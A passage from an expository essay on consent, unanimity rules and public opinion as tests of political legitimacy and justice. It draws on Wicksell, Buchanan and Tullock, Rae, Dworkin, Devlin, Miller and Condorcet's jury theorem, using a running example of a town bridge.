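If the council's authority rests only on consent, it can charge only the people who signed. A bridge that costs $40,000 a year would then cost each of the ninety about $444, instead of the $400 each would pay if a hundred people shared the cost. Some might refuse at that price, and each would have a reason to let the others pay and then use the bridge for free. A toll gate would help by charging people who use the bridge. The council could also promise to build only if all ninety sign. A single refusal would then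 stop the project, so nobody could refuse and still use the bridge for free, though someone might still refuse in the hope of a discount.

### Giving every taxpayer a veto

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought that a parliament could build something close to consent into taxation. As Thomas (2023) describes in *Knut Wicksell*, he proposed in 1896 that legislators vote on each item of spending together with the tax that pays for it, and adopt the package only if the vote is unanimous. He wanted taxation to be just in the way that voluntary exchange is, where nobody has to pay more for a thing than she thinks it is worth.

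An equal tax would rarely pass this test, but a different division of the cost might. Suppose ninety residents value the bridge at $500 a year each, and ten value it at $100. The total is $46,000, more than the $40,000 cost. If everybody pays $400, the ninety gain $100 each and the ten lose $300 each, so the ten will refuse. But if the ninety pay $440 each and the ten pay $40 each, the council still raises $40,000 and every resident gains $60, so all 100 could vote for it.

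If the total value were only $38,000, no division of the cost could leave everyone better off. Wicksell also concluded the converse, that failure to find a division everyone accepts is the only possible proof that a project isn't worth its cost. That goes too far, because a resident who values the bridge at $500 has a reason to say $100 and get a lower bill. If enough people do this, the vote will fail even though the project is worthwhile.

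Thomas reports that Wicksell expected the government to do more under his unanimity rule, because people would stop opposing useful projects once they knew that nobody could overcharge them. Swedish farmers who were otherwise unrepresented in parliament once had the right to veto new taxes. Wicksell also worried about obstruction and was willing to accept approximate unanimity.

### How many people should have to agree

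In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock tried to answer how close to unanimity a voting rule should come. They imagine someone choosing a rule before she knows which side she will be on in later decisions. She weighs the risk that other people will impose decisions that harm her against the time and bargaining it takes to reach decisions.

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of the book, explains that the first cost falls as the rule gets stricter. If any resident could order repairs to her own street at everyone's expense, the town would repair far too many streets. If every decision needs every resident's agreement, nobody can impose one on anyone else. Bargaining costs rise as the rule gets stricter, slowly at first and then steeply. When a proposal needs 51 of 100 votes, its supporters can replace a voter who asks for too much,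 but if it needs all 100, they can't replace anyone, so each resident can hold out for most of the gain.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total. Invented figures for a town of 100, in dollars per resident, show how this works:

| Yes votes required | Cost of imposed decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if homes are at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 200 | 20 | 220 | 2,020 |
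| 67 | 110 | 40 | 150 | 1,440 |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 130 | 980 |
| 90 | 20 | 200 | 220 | 800 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For ordinary decisions, she would choose the rule that requires 80 votes. The last column keeps the same bargaining costs but assumes that a resident could lose her house to a bad decision, so she would want to require 90 votes. The calculation does not single out a bare majority, and it gives a reason to use different rules for different decisions. The chapter's example is land use, where a town may need near-consensus among the neighbours before it lets an owner depart from the zoning plan.

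Unanimity has a special place in this theory because it is the only rule under which nobody can impose a loss on anybody else. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that people give it up only to reduce the bargaining it requires, and that they could all agree to give it up. A resident who expects to win some votes and lose others may prefer the 80-vote rule to a veto for everyone. If all residents reason this way, they unanimously adopt a rule that lets eighty of them overrule twenty.

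This is close to Locke's idea that people who join a community agree to let the majority decide, but it also explains why they would agree. That explanation depends on their not knowing which side they will be on. A family whose house stands where the approach road would go already knows which side it will be on, and would rather keep its veto.

### What a veto protects

When residents disagree under a unanimity rule, those who want a change lose. Suppose sixty residents want a bridge and forty don't. If the town has no bridge, the forty can block its construction. If the town already has one, the sixty can block its removal. The same preferences lead to opposite results, depending on whether a bridge already exists. Under majority rule, the town would have a bridge in both cases.

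The political scientist Douglas Rae pressed this objection against Buchanan and Tullock, among others, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). He cites the observation that a government chooses a policy by doing nothing as much as by acting. The sixty residents without a bridge never consented to going without one. Rae concludes that it is logically impossible for everyone to have a right of consent over everything that governs them. A veto also protects what people already own. In his example, it would let me keep my twenty-seventh fur coat while your sick child went hungry.

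Rae had earlier worked out how often people get their way under different rules. In a committee of five whose members decide independently, a member gets her way 11/16 of the time under majority rule, according to Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*. This assumes that each member is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, so that she wins whenever at least two of the other four agree with her. Under unanimity, on the same assumptions, she always wins when she opposes a proposal, but when she favours one she wins only if all four others do too. Her chance is

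½ × 1 + ½ × 1/16 = 17/32,

or about 53 per cent, compared with 69 per cent under majority rule.

This calculation treats an unwanted change as no worse than an unwanted failure to change. Rae points out that a conservative might disagree. The family on the approach road might disagree too, because they would lose their house if the town built the bridge, while a commuter would lose twenty minutes a day if it didn't.

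Buchanan and Tullock account for worthwhile changes that a veto blocks by including bargains that people never manage to strike in the cost of reaching agreement. If a veto stops a town from building a bridge, they and Rae could therefore give the same total cost, but they disagree about what kind of cost it is. For Buchanan and Tullock, a commuter who wanted the bridge has suffered from a failed negotiation, while for Rae the other residents have imposed something on her. If Rae is right, a unanimity rule doesn't free people from decisions they never agreed to, and that freedom was what made the rule look uniquely legitimate.

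Paying the losers can sometimes win their consent. If the bridge would bring ninety-nine residents $300 a year each and cost the ferry owner $5,000, they could each give him $60 and all be better off. But he could demand $25,000 for his vote, which would leave them about $47 each. And no payment can make the rich agree to give up money for nothing, so a unanimity rule can't correct an unfair distribution of wealth. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) stresses that Wicksell knew this and thought his rule would be just only if people started from a just distribution.

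### Contracts nobody signed

If actual consent is rare and vetoes are unfair, the council might say that the ten would have agreed to the tax had they thought about it properly. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of argument in 1973. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of an actual one. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. You can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have said yes on Monday.

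Dworkin thought that arguments from hypothetical agreement can still make a point about fairness. In another of his examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to go on because he is winning. The others tell him he would have agreed beforehand to throw in such a hand. Since there was no actual agreement, they mean that throwing in the hand is so plainly fair that only someone who stood to gain from continuing would object. If so, its fairness justifies throwing it in, and the imaginary agreement is just a way of describing that fairness.

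Economists also use a form of hypothetical agreement. Under a test that Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939, a change counts as an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. With a flat tax of $400, the ninety residents who value the bridge at $500 gain a total of $9,000 and the other ten lose a total of $3,000, so the bridge passes. But the ten could reasonably have agreed to it only if they had received the $3,000. As Rae says, making the compensation hypothetical removes the connection to consent.

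David Enoch argued in 2017 that Dworkin's objection doesn't cover every case, because autonomy includes two things that people value. One is having the final say over their own affairs, which only actual consent can respect. The other is living in a way that fits their deepest commitments, without being alienated from what happens to them. Hypothetical consent can matter for the second. Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient for permission, but it matters a great deal whether she would have accepted the treatment, given her religion and priorities.

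That is a real use for hypothetical consent, but it is of limited help to the council. The doctors rely on it because they can't wake the patient, whereas the council can ask the ten, who have said no. It might still matter whether the tax fits their deeper commitments. A resident who believes that a town should look after its sick may resent the bill without feeling that the clinic's bridge is something alien that others have forced on her. That would make the bill easier for her to live with, but she still wouldn't have agreed to it.

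### Agreement among reasonable people

Some political philosophers ask what people could agree on under suitable conditions, without treating the answer as a contract. Under Jürgen Habermas's discourse principle, probably the best-known example, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. The discussion must be free and equal, with no pressure except the force of the better argument. Fuerstein (2014) explains in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct* that Habermas and the philosopher Joshua Cohen didn't expect citizens ever to agree fully, but treated unforced rational consensus as an ideal that defines when a decision is legitimate.

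By this standard, the people on the far bank count as much as the taxpayers, since the road would affect them. The council would need reasons that both groups could accept, so it couldn't justify its decision by pointing to a majority.

John Rawls doubted that free people would ever share one religion or philosophy, however well they reasoned. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks endorse the same basic political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should run their own lives.

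He contrasted this with a mere truce, which he called a *modus vivendi*. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century often tolerated each other only because neither side could win, and either would have stopped doing so if it had grown strong enough. Suppose the two banks of the river have equal populations and agree to share the council seats equally. Then a hundred new houses go up on one bank. If its residents immediately demand more seats, the agreement was only a truce, but if they keep to it because they think it is fair, it was more than that. A survey taken before the houses were built couldn't have shown which it was, because residents of both banks would have said they supported the arrangement.

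An overlapping consensus may look like spurious unanimity, because the people in it also agree for different reasons. Rawls would answer that citizens share some reasons too, such as the idea that they are free and equal, and that officials should rely on those shared reasons when they justify basic principles in public.

Estlund gives the most careful statement of the general requirement, which is that nobody may use power over other people without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He uses this to argue against rule by experts. Even if some residents do know best, others could reasonably doubt any claim about which ones do. The word "qualified" matters because without it a single fanatic could make every government illegitimate. Valentini (2010), in *Justice and Democracy*, gives an easy case of an objection that nobody has to satisfy, in which a man objects to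 an arrangement because it doesn't give him absolute power.

### Losing touch with what people say

Cases are harder when an objection is unusual but not absurd. Suppose nine of the ten residents object to the price, and one objects because she believes the river is sacred. If the council decides that her view is unqualified, it has one fewer objector to answer. If it also decides that the nine haven't understood the forecasts, it has unanimity among the people whose views it counts, although nobody has changed their mind.

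All of these theories face a version of this problem. To make agreement possible, theorists have to set aside ignorance, pressure, selfishness and unreasonable views. The more they set aside, the less the result depends on what people have said, and the more it depends on the theorist's judgment of what counts as ignorant or unreasonable. But if they set nothing aside, actual refusals, like those of the ten residents, still prevent a consensus.

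Estlund sees a danger in letting a group decide who is qualified to object, because the members of a cult could all accept that only they are qualified. He concludes that the standard for who is qualified must be true, and not merely acceptable to the people it picks out. That seems correct, but it means the theory rests on a claim that no agreement supports.

Habermas can reply that he wants actual discussions, because nobody can discover by private reflection what everyone else could accept. This keeps the theory connected to real people while they are talking. But discussions end with some participants unpersuaded, and someone then has to judge whether better conditions would have persuaded them. Fuerstein considers a division of labour, in which ideal agreement defines legitimacy and real citizens try to work out what their ideal counterparts would accept. He rejects this too, partly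 because it cuts the connection between the ideal and actual politics.

He also asks why people who argue about politics should aim for agreement. If only agreement mattered, any conclusion would do as long as everyone shared it, as with driving on the left or the right. But people argue about the death penalty because they think some answers are better than others, and they keep arguing even when it makes the disagreement worse. This resembles Dworkin's point about poker, that when everybody would agree because the reasons are good, we can look at the reasons themselves.

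A more modest reply is that these theories limit the justifications officials may give, and were never meant to replace consent. A council that has to give the ten dissenters reasons they could accept can't say that the bridge pleases God, or that their interests matter less. It can point to the clinic, the cost and the fairness of the vote. The dissenters may still say no, but the council has treated them as people it owes an explanation. This is probably the most defensible use of hypothetical agreement, and it hardly depends on the ninety yes votes.

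### Fair procedures without consensus

According to another group of theories, a decision is legitimate because people made it by a procedure that treated them as equals. They need not agree about what to do, and those who lose can still think the decision is wrong.

Valentini explains why equal say might matter even if some people judge better than others. Friends splitting a restaurant bill can sensibly leave the sums to the one with a doctorate in mathematics, because they agree about what would make an answer correct. Citizens who disagree about justice often have no such shared standard. One thinks a policy is right if it follows God's commands, another if it makes people happier overall, so they would choose different experts. She argues that when disagreement is this deep and is reasonable on all sides, democracy is a requirement of justice and not just a useful tool. Putting one side's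 experts in charge would mean treating the other side's judgment as worth less.

Majority rule has a good claim to be the procedure that treats people equally when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that always produces a result (even if it is a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when someone changes their vote. Unanimity does not treat the options alike, because it favours the status quo.

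A fair procedure can still produce a bad result. Valentini gives the example of Swiss voters banning the building of minarets in 2009, which she expects most of her readers to think unjust. The usual safeguard is to prevent votes from overriding basic rights, but she notes that the ban didn't obviously violate one, because Muslims could still practise their religion.

Equal votes also don't guarantee that everyone has an equal chance of winning. Suppose a resident agrees with the majority on 70 per cent of questions, and her views on different questions are independent. The chance that she loses ten votes in a row is about six in a million. If the same ten residents lose ten in a row, the cause is a permanent minority in the town rather than bad luck. Its members can reasonably complain that their votes never make a difference, even though each vote was fair on its own.

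Residents may also disagree about the procedure. The ten might want a two-thirds rule, or a separate vote for the people on the far bank. If a procedure needed everyone's acceptance before it could bind anyone, choosing a procedure would raise the same problem as requiring unanimity on the decision itself. Defenders of procedural legitimacy can avoid this by saying that a fair procedure binds people because it is fair, whether or not they accept it. The town then has to decide which procedures are fair by argument rather than by vote.

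If this view is right, the size of the majority matters less than the council probably thinks. In a properly run referendum, fifty-one votes would authorise the bridge as much as ninety would, provided the town respected everyone's basic rights. A fairly elected council could build it even if most people in a survey were opposed, though that might be unwise. A construction company that got the same ninety yeses in the same survey would have no right to make anyone pay for the bridge.

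## Consensus as a test of justice

Suppose the council raises the money for its bridge without taxing anybody who objects. It then runs the approach road through the settlement on the far bank and pays the families there half of what their houses are worth. Everyone in the town thinks this is fair, and the families say so too when the council asks them. This agreement may not seem to settle whether the families have received what they are owed. Still, several philosophers have thought that an account of justice must at least start from what people want or believe, because it is hard to see where else it could start.

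### From desired to desirable

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. He reasoned that each person desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everybody taken together.

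The standard objection comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means "able to be seen", so seeing a thing proves that it is visible. But "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire plenty of things that aren't worth desiring. An official's desire for a bribe proves only that a bribe can be desired.

Mill's defenders point out that he called desire "evidence", and that he had already said nobody can prove, in the ordinary sense, what is worth having for its own sake. On their reading, desire helps us learn what is valuable roughly as eyesight helps us learn facts. Eyesight can be wrong, as when a straight stick looks bent in water, but without it we would have little idea what the world looks like. Likewise, if nobody had ever wanted happiness for its own sake, no argument could have convinced anyone that it was worth having. This reading seems fair, and it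 means that desire can be mistaken about what is worth having.

The step from each person's happiness to everyone's looks worse, because a person who wants her own happiness may not care about anybody else's. Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, their sum must be a good. That repairs the argument, but a sum doesn't depend on who gets what. If the road makes 900 people slightly happier and ten families miserable, the total may still go up. So even if everything people desire is good, we don't know whether the families got what they are owed.

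### If everyone thinks it just

The simplest way to derive justice from agreement is to ask people what they think is just instead of what they want. On this view, if everyone in a society thinks something is just, then it is just in that society.

Thomsen, in *Why Should We Care What the Public Thinks?*, gives slavery, racism and sexism as examples of important moral issues on which the public was gravely mistaken in the fairly recent past. A defender of the simple view can reply that there was never a real consensus for slavery, because nobody asked the slaves. This reply is sound but limited, and it means that "everyone" has to include the people harmed.

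People sometimes agree to arrangements that disadvantage them. In 1908 a group of British women founded a national league to oppose giving women the parliamentary vote. Not all British women, or even nearly all, shared their view, but it is easy to imagine a society in which they would have, especially since people who have never had something often don't complain of lacking it.

The political theorist Michael Walzer comes close to accepting the simple view in such cases. He holds that justice means distributing each good according to what it means to the members of a society. According to *Political Theory, Public Opinion and Real Politics* (Baderin, 2013), Walzer concludes that a caste society is just if it follows its members' shared understandings. He avoids the same conclusion about slavery by refusing to count agreement that masters extort from slaves. He also says that where families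 exchange women as if they were goods, the women's resistance is enough to make the practice unjust.

Baderin objects that Walzer's rule about whose agreement counts doesn't come from the society's own opinions. A slaveholding society may well believe that slaves' views are worthless. When Walzer says that coerced agreement doesn't count, and that women must be able to take part, he relies on an ideal of equality that would hold whatever the society thought. But if the women did agree to being exchanged, Walzer seems prepared to call the exchanges just. Most people who find that hard to accept are probably judging the practice by what it does to the women.

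The simple view also makes it hard to say what people are thinking about when they think about justice. A resident who wonders whether half the value of a house is fair compensation might consider what the families will lose, who gains from the road and whether it could go somewhere else. If the simple view were true, she should ignore all that and find out what her neighbours think, while they should be finding out what she thinks. The first person to call slavery unjust would also have been wrong until enough people agreed.

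Thomsen raises a related dilemma in discussing whether courts should punish criminals as the public wants. If people have no good reasons for a moral belief, nobody else should be guided by it. If they do have good reasons, we can consider those reasons themselves, and giving the belief extra weight would count them twice. The best reply is that the belief is evidence of reasons we might have missed or misjudged.

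### The man in the jury box

The most famous modern argument for giving public morality authority of its own was about sex. In 1957 an official committee under John Wolfenden recommended that Britain stop prosecuting men for homosexual acts in private. It held that some private morality was "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, disagreed with the principle, though he declined to give an opinion on the recommendation. His argument has three steps:

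1. Shared ideas about right and wrong hold a society together, as its government does.
2. A society may use the law to protect whatever it needs in order to exist, which is why it may punish treason.
3. So it may use the law to protect its shared morality, and no kind of private behaviour is beyond the law's reach in principle.

Lawmakers then need to know what the shared morality is. Devlin wanted more than a majority but less than every citizen's assent. Under his standard of "the man in the jury box", a moral judgment belongs to society if any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to all agree on it after discussion. They needn't have reached it by reasoning, since he thought moral judgments were mostly a matter of feeling. He considered deep and genuine disgust a good sign that a practice was reaching the limits of tolerance.

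Requiring twelve jurors to be unanimous is stricter than it sounds. If 90 per cent of people condemn something, twelve people chosen at random will all condemn it before any discussion only 28 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent condemn it, the figure is still only 54 per cent. But Devlin's jurors talk first, and a group that leans heavily one way often becomes unanimous for reasons that have little to do with the merits.

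He also wanted lawmakers to allow as much freedom as the survival of society permits, respect privacy where they can, and be slow to pass new moral laws, because the next generation may not share the indignation behind them. On homosexuality, he said people should ask themselves calmly whether they regarded it as "a vice so abominable that its mere presence is an offence". If they really did, he didn't see how anyone could deny society the right to eradicate it.

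The first step in Devlin's argument needs evidence that he didn't provide. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that a society can change its mind about sexual morality without falling apart, just as it can change its form of government. Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, and society there did not fall apart.

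Devlin's argument also depends little on whether the shared morality is right. He compared moral dissent to rebellion, which a government can't tolerate even if historians later decide that the rebels had the better cause. By the same reasoning, a society held together by a belief in slavery could punish people for helping slaves escape. So if the first step is true, Devlin's consensus is a test of what a society needs to preserve itself, but treating it as a test of justice requires a further assumption.

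### Reactions that don't count

Ronald Dworkin replied to Devlin in 1966. He accepted that a community's morality can matter to its laws, but denied that Devlin had shown how to find it. When people condemn something, they may be taking a moral position, or they may just be reacting. Dworkin thought that a reaction fails to be a moral position if it rests on one of four things:

- Prejudice, as when someone condemns gay men for not being "real men". This holds against people something that the speaker's own moral standards wouldn't normally treat as a fault.
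- Personal aversion, as in "they make me sick". A moral view should explain why the disgust is appropriate, so the disgust can't be the reason for the view.
- A false factual belief, such as that homosexual acts ruin people's health, which the speaker holds on evidence that she would laugh at on any other subject.
- Repetition of others, as when someone says that everybody knows it is a sin.

A person with a moral position must be willing to apply her reason for it to other cases. If she condemns gay men because she thinks sex should lead to children, she should also condemn married couples who use contraception or explain why their case is different.

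Suppose 90 people out of 100 want to ban a practice. Twenty want the ban out of prejudice, 25 out of disgust, 15 because they are wrong about the facts, and 10 because they are repeating what they have heard. On Dworkin's view, only the remaining 20 have taken a moral position, so a legislator who cites the community's morality as a reason for the ban can count only those 20 people as support.

One difficulty is that many ordinary moral convictions might fail this test. *Who cares what the people think?* (Baderin, Busen and colleagues, 2018) describes research by Jonathan Haidt and others in which people said that incest was wrong because it does harm, but still said it was wrong when given cases in which no harm was possible. Dworkin could say that these people were looking for reasons to justify an aversion. Devlin would probably say that they had a real moral conviction but, like most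 people, were bad at explaining it.

A view can also pass Dworkin's test and still be wrong. A slaveholder might have worked out a consistent theory of natural hierarchy without holding any belief that the evidence available to him would have shown to be false. The test removes bad grounds for saying that the public has reached a moral judgment, but someone still has to decide whether that judgment is correct.

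### Devlin's later defenders

According to Lacey (2022) in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought that Hart had won his debate with Devlin. But when a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book in 2013, well over half the contributors thought that Devlin had made the stronger case.

Much of this support is for a claim that doesn't involve public opinion. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1999), in *Devlin Was Right*, denies that there is a principled line that lets the state punish conduct for being harmful but never for being immoral. The legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy (1999), in *Moral reasons and the limitation of liberty*, substantially agreed, which he called "deeply disturbing". Devlin had argued similarly that only a moral principle, the sanctity of life, could explain why English law did not accept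 a victim's consent as a defence to murder.

If Gerald Dworkin's argument is right, the law may sometimes punish an act because it is wrong. It doesn't follow that an act is wrong because people find it intolerable. A legislator could accept the whole argument and still think that the man in the jury box is often mistaken about what is wrong.

In his later essays, Devlin also argued that educated people have no special standing to settle moral questions in a democracy, because everyone can tell right from wrong. This is a reasonable objection to letting philosophers write the criminal code. But it concerns who should decide, not whether the decision is just, since a juror entitled to decide a case can still convict an innocent person.

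### Preferences about how other people fare

Ronald Dworkin later distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person gets for herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He argued that when a government justifies a policy by adding up what people want, it should leave out external preferences, even sincere and considered ones, because otherwise some people count for more than others.

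Suppose a town of 100 can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty residents want to swim and sixty want to see plays, but fifteen of the sixty admire athletes so much that they vote for the pool anyway. The pool wins 55 to 45, although more people would have used the theatre. Each swimmer's wish has in effect counted more than once, because people who wouldn't swim also voted for the pool. The effect is more sinister if the fifteen vote against the theatre because they despise the people who go there, since a despised group can then lose simply because others want it to.

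John Harsanyi reached a similar position on utilitarian grounds. He excluded antisocial preferences because a theory founded on goodwill towards people can't require anyone to help satisfy another person's ill will. He later proposed excluding all preferences about how others fare, including kind ones.

The objection is that excluding external preferences removes many of the preferences most relevant to justice. A resident who wants the bridge because people on the far bank have no clinic has an external preference, as did free people who wanted to abolish slavery. If the council discards such preferences, it will count the commuter's wish to save twenty minutes but ignore the only answers from people who were thinking about fairness.

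Dworkin has a good reply to part of this. The people on the far bank have their own preference for a clinic, which the council should count in full, and the resident's concern for them shouldn't make it count twice. If she thinks justice requires a clinic, she can say so, and the council should treat that as an argument to assess rather than a want to satisfy. Dworkin's reply works less well for those who can't express their own preferences, such as people not yet born. They depend on other people caring about them, and a council that counts only personal preferences will give their interests no weight unless it adds them itself.

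Dworkin's reply implies that preferences need different treatment from beliefs about justice. A preference for swimming gives the council some reason to build a pool, even if the swimmer can't defend it. But a belief that half the value of a house is fair compensation gives the council a reason to pay that amount only if some argument supports it.

### Four jobs for public opinion

Building on work by the political theorist Adam Swift, Baderin asks what use a theorist of justice could make of evidence about what people think, and examines four answers.

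Public opinion might first be a source of knowledge. Baderin accepts this only for two kinds of evidence, neither of which requires theorists to defer to the majority. One is how people respond to carefully described, unfamiliar cases. A philosopher who has defended a principle of equality for twenty years would find it hard to judge a new case about inheritance without applying that principle, whereas someone with no theory could. The other is interviews about how people live, which can reveal conflicts between values that theorists hadn't noticed.

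Opinion might also limit what is feasible. A democracy will find it hard to keep a policy that nearly everybody hates. Baderin agrees in principle but finds the limits hard to measure, because they change with how people see the choice. Inheritance tax is unpopular in Britain and the United States when pollsters ask about it alone. Some people who think it unfair might accept it if the alternative were a higher tax on something else or a cut in services. In any case, such a limit restricts only how much justice a town can achieve for now. If voters would never agree to pay the families more than half, that may be a reason to settle for half, but their refusal doesn't make half fair.

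The third answer is that democracy requires theorists to adjust their principles to public opinion. Baderin rejects this because democratic legitimacy comes from honouring people's decisions, and an opinion poll only measures their preferences. People who answer a poll haven't decided anything unless they know and intend that their answers will feed into a decision. Theorists can serve democracy better by putting their arguments in terms that other citizens can understand and reject.

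Finally, opinion might be part of what justice is, so that suitably corrected public beliefs make an arrangement just. Baderin rejects this view too. Anyone who holds it must either correct public opinion somehow or accept whatever prejudices people happen to have. But Enoch's question about the watch battery arises again, because if opinion makes things just, it is unclear what the corrections are for.

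### Miller and the inheritance tax

The political philosopher David Miller, who has used surveys more than almost anyone in his field, has the most developed answer to this problem. He thinks people's particular judgments are often biased or misinformed but rest on more basic principles. A theorist can use those principles to criticise the judgments, and so correct public opinion by standards the public already holds.

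Inheritance shows how this is meant to work. In national election surveys between 1984 and 2004, nearly 90 per cent of Americans agreed that society should do all it can to give people equal chances of success. Most also opposed taxing inherited wealth, which gives some people much better opportunities than others. Miller, in *Doing Political Philosophy*, describes three ways to remove the conflict. A theorist could restrict inheritance, weaken the idea of equal opportunity until inheritance no longer violates it, or allow inheritance but give every young adult a sum of money to compensate. He thinks any of these solutions could reflect popular belief, even though it would recommend something people hadn't previously been willing to accept.

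Baderin doubts that the principles really underlie people's judgments. At workshops in Britain, people often said that inheritance tax was unfair because it took money from those who had worked hard for it. When the organisers pointed out that the heirs hadn't worked for it, people kept their view and said that the family as a whole had earned it. They seemed surer that the tax was wrong than of any reason why. A theorist who still treats the principle as what they really think and the judgment as the mistake is choosing between them on grounds that public opinion doesn't supply.

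Miller replied that he wants a rational reconstruction of people's beliefs, meaning what they would believe if they thought their position through consistently, rather than a map of what they believe now. He thinks everyone would have reason to accept the result, but he doesn't expect everyone to accept it. This fairly describes what a theorist can offer someone who wants to be consistent. But his own example shows that there may be three consistent positions to choose from, much as Savage could have removed the conflict in his choices by changing either of them.

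Miller's stronger argument is against the alternative, in which philosophers consult only their own intuitions. Those who do so disagree with one another, and they are an unrepresentative sample. In a 1999 American survey, 80 per cent of philosophers called themselves liberal, compared with 18 per cent of the public. Most people think desert matters a great deal to fair pay, but few political philosophers give it a basic role, perhaps because they have already concluded on other grounds that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. Miller compares this to adjusting the data to save a hypothesis.

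He therefore starts with a theory and checks it against surveys and experiments. His theory is that different relationships call for different principles: need in close communities, desert among people who work together for mutual advantage, and equality among citizens. The evidence partly fits this theory. When people divide rewards among strangers who performed differently, they favour the better performers, but they also lean towards equal shares more than he had predicted. He now suggests that people fall back on equality when they can't tell who deserves what.

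A theorist who works like this is using public opinion mainly as evidence. Miller has written that a whole society could fail to recognise the right principle for some relationship and be "radically unjust" as a result, which could hardly happen if the society's beliefs determined what is just. On that reading, he and Baderin agree more than their exchange suggests, and the important question is how good the evidence from public opinion is.

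### A hundred and one voters

The strongest argument that consensus is a good test of justice comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter is more likely than not to choose the correct one. Suppose also that voters make their mistakes independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and the chance that it is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

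Three voters are enough to show why. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. For 101 voters, we add up the chances of every result from 51 correct votes to 101:

Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) of C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*) ≈ 0.98

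Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. The same arithmetic works against voters who are more often wrong than right:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Before relying on a majority's view about justice, we need to know which column applies, and we can't learn that from the vote itself. Thomsen's examples of past errors suggest that the second column applied to some questions. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer apart from the vote, so it can't help anyone who thinks that agreement itself makes an arrangement just.

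The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose voters are each right 65 per cent of the time on four questions out of five, but a prejudice they all grew up with lowers this to 40 per cent on the fifth. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time on average. But the majority of 101 will almost always be right on the first four questions and almost always wrong on the fifth, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, instead of the 98 per cent it would reach if the voters' errors were independent. Adding a million more voters won't improve on 80 per cent, because they have the prejudice too.

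Near-unanimity is surprising on these assumptions. If 101 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, about 61 of them will usually vote for the correct answer, and 91 almost never will. A vote of 91 to 10 therefore suggests either that the question is much easier than we thought or that something influenced many of the voters in the same way. Everybody agrees that torturing children for fun is wrong, presumably because the question is easy. Free people in a slave society may agree that slavery is just because they have all heard the same sermons and profit from the same plantations. A large consensus is consistent with either explanation, so we need to look at how people came to hold the view.

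Thomsen describes two influences that could push many people the same way. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. If people judge what a crime deserves by starting from the current sentence, their agreement may reflect little more than that sentence. The other is disgust. In experiments by Simone Schnall and colleagues, people who sat at a sticky desk next to an overflowing bin judged other people's conduct more harshly, though the effect depended on how sensitive they said they were. This would count directly against Devlin's use of disgust. However, a 2015 review by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that such effects are small on average and might vanish after accounting for unpublished studies.

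Even opinions that are better than chance aren't always worth adding. Thomsen notes that if some people guess how many beans are in a jar and others measure it, combining the guesses with the measurements makes the result less accurate. He thinks specialists in criminal justice are like the people who measure. Bennett (2014), in *Public Opinion and Democratic Control of Sentencing Policy*, is less sure. He agrees that experts are probably better at predicting whether a sentence will deter crime. But nobody can measure how serious a wrong is, and a jury that discusses a case carefully may notice considerations that a single judge would miss. The same could be true of the compensation, because a surveyor knows what the houses would sell for but may know less than the neighbours about what it means to lose one.

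### Groups that had to agree

Critics of surveys about justice often say that people answer out of self-interest. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tried to prevent this by having laboratory subjects agree on a principle before they knew how they would fare under it. The idea comes from a thought experiment by Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own position would agree to make the worst-off as well off as possible.

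*Choosing Justice* (1992) reports the main experiments, in which groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland discussed how a society should distribute income. Each group had to agree unanimously on one principle. The principles on offer were to maximise the lowest income, to maximise the average income, to maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, and to maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. The researchers then used the group's principle to select a set of incomes, assigned each student to one of them at random and paid them accordingly.

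These invented incomes illustrate the difference:

| Society | Incomes of the five members | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100, 60, 40, 20, 5 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 70, 50, 40, 30, 15 | 41 | 15 |
| C | 36, 34, 32, 30, 18 | 30 | 18 |

Maximising the average selects A, and Rawls's principle selects C. A group that guarantees a minimum of 12 and then maximises the average gets B.

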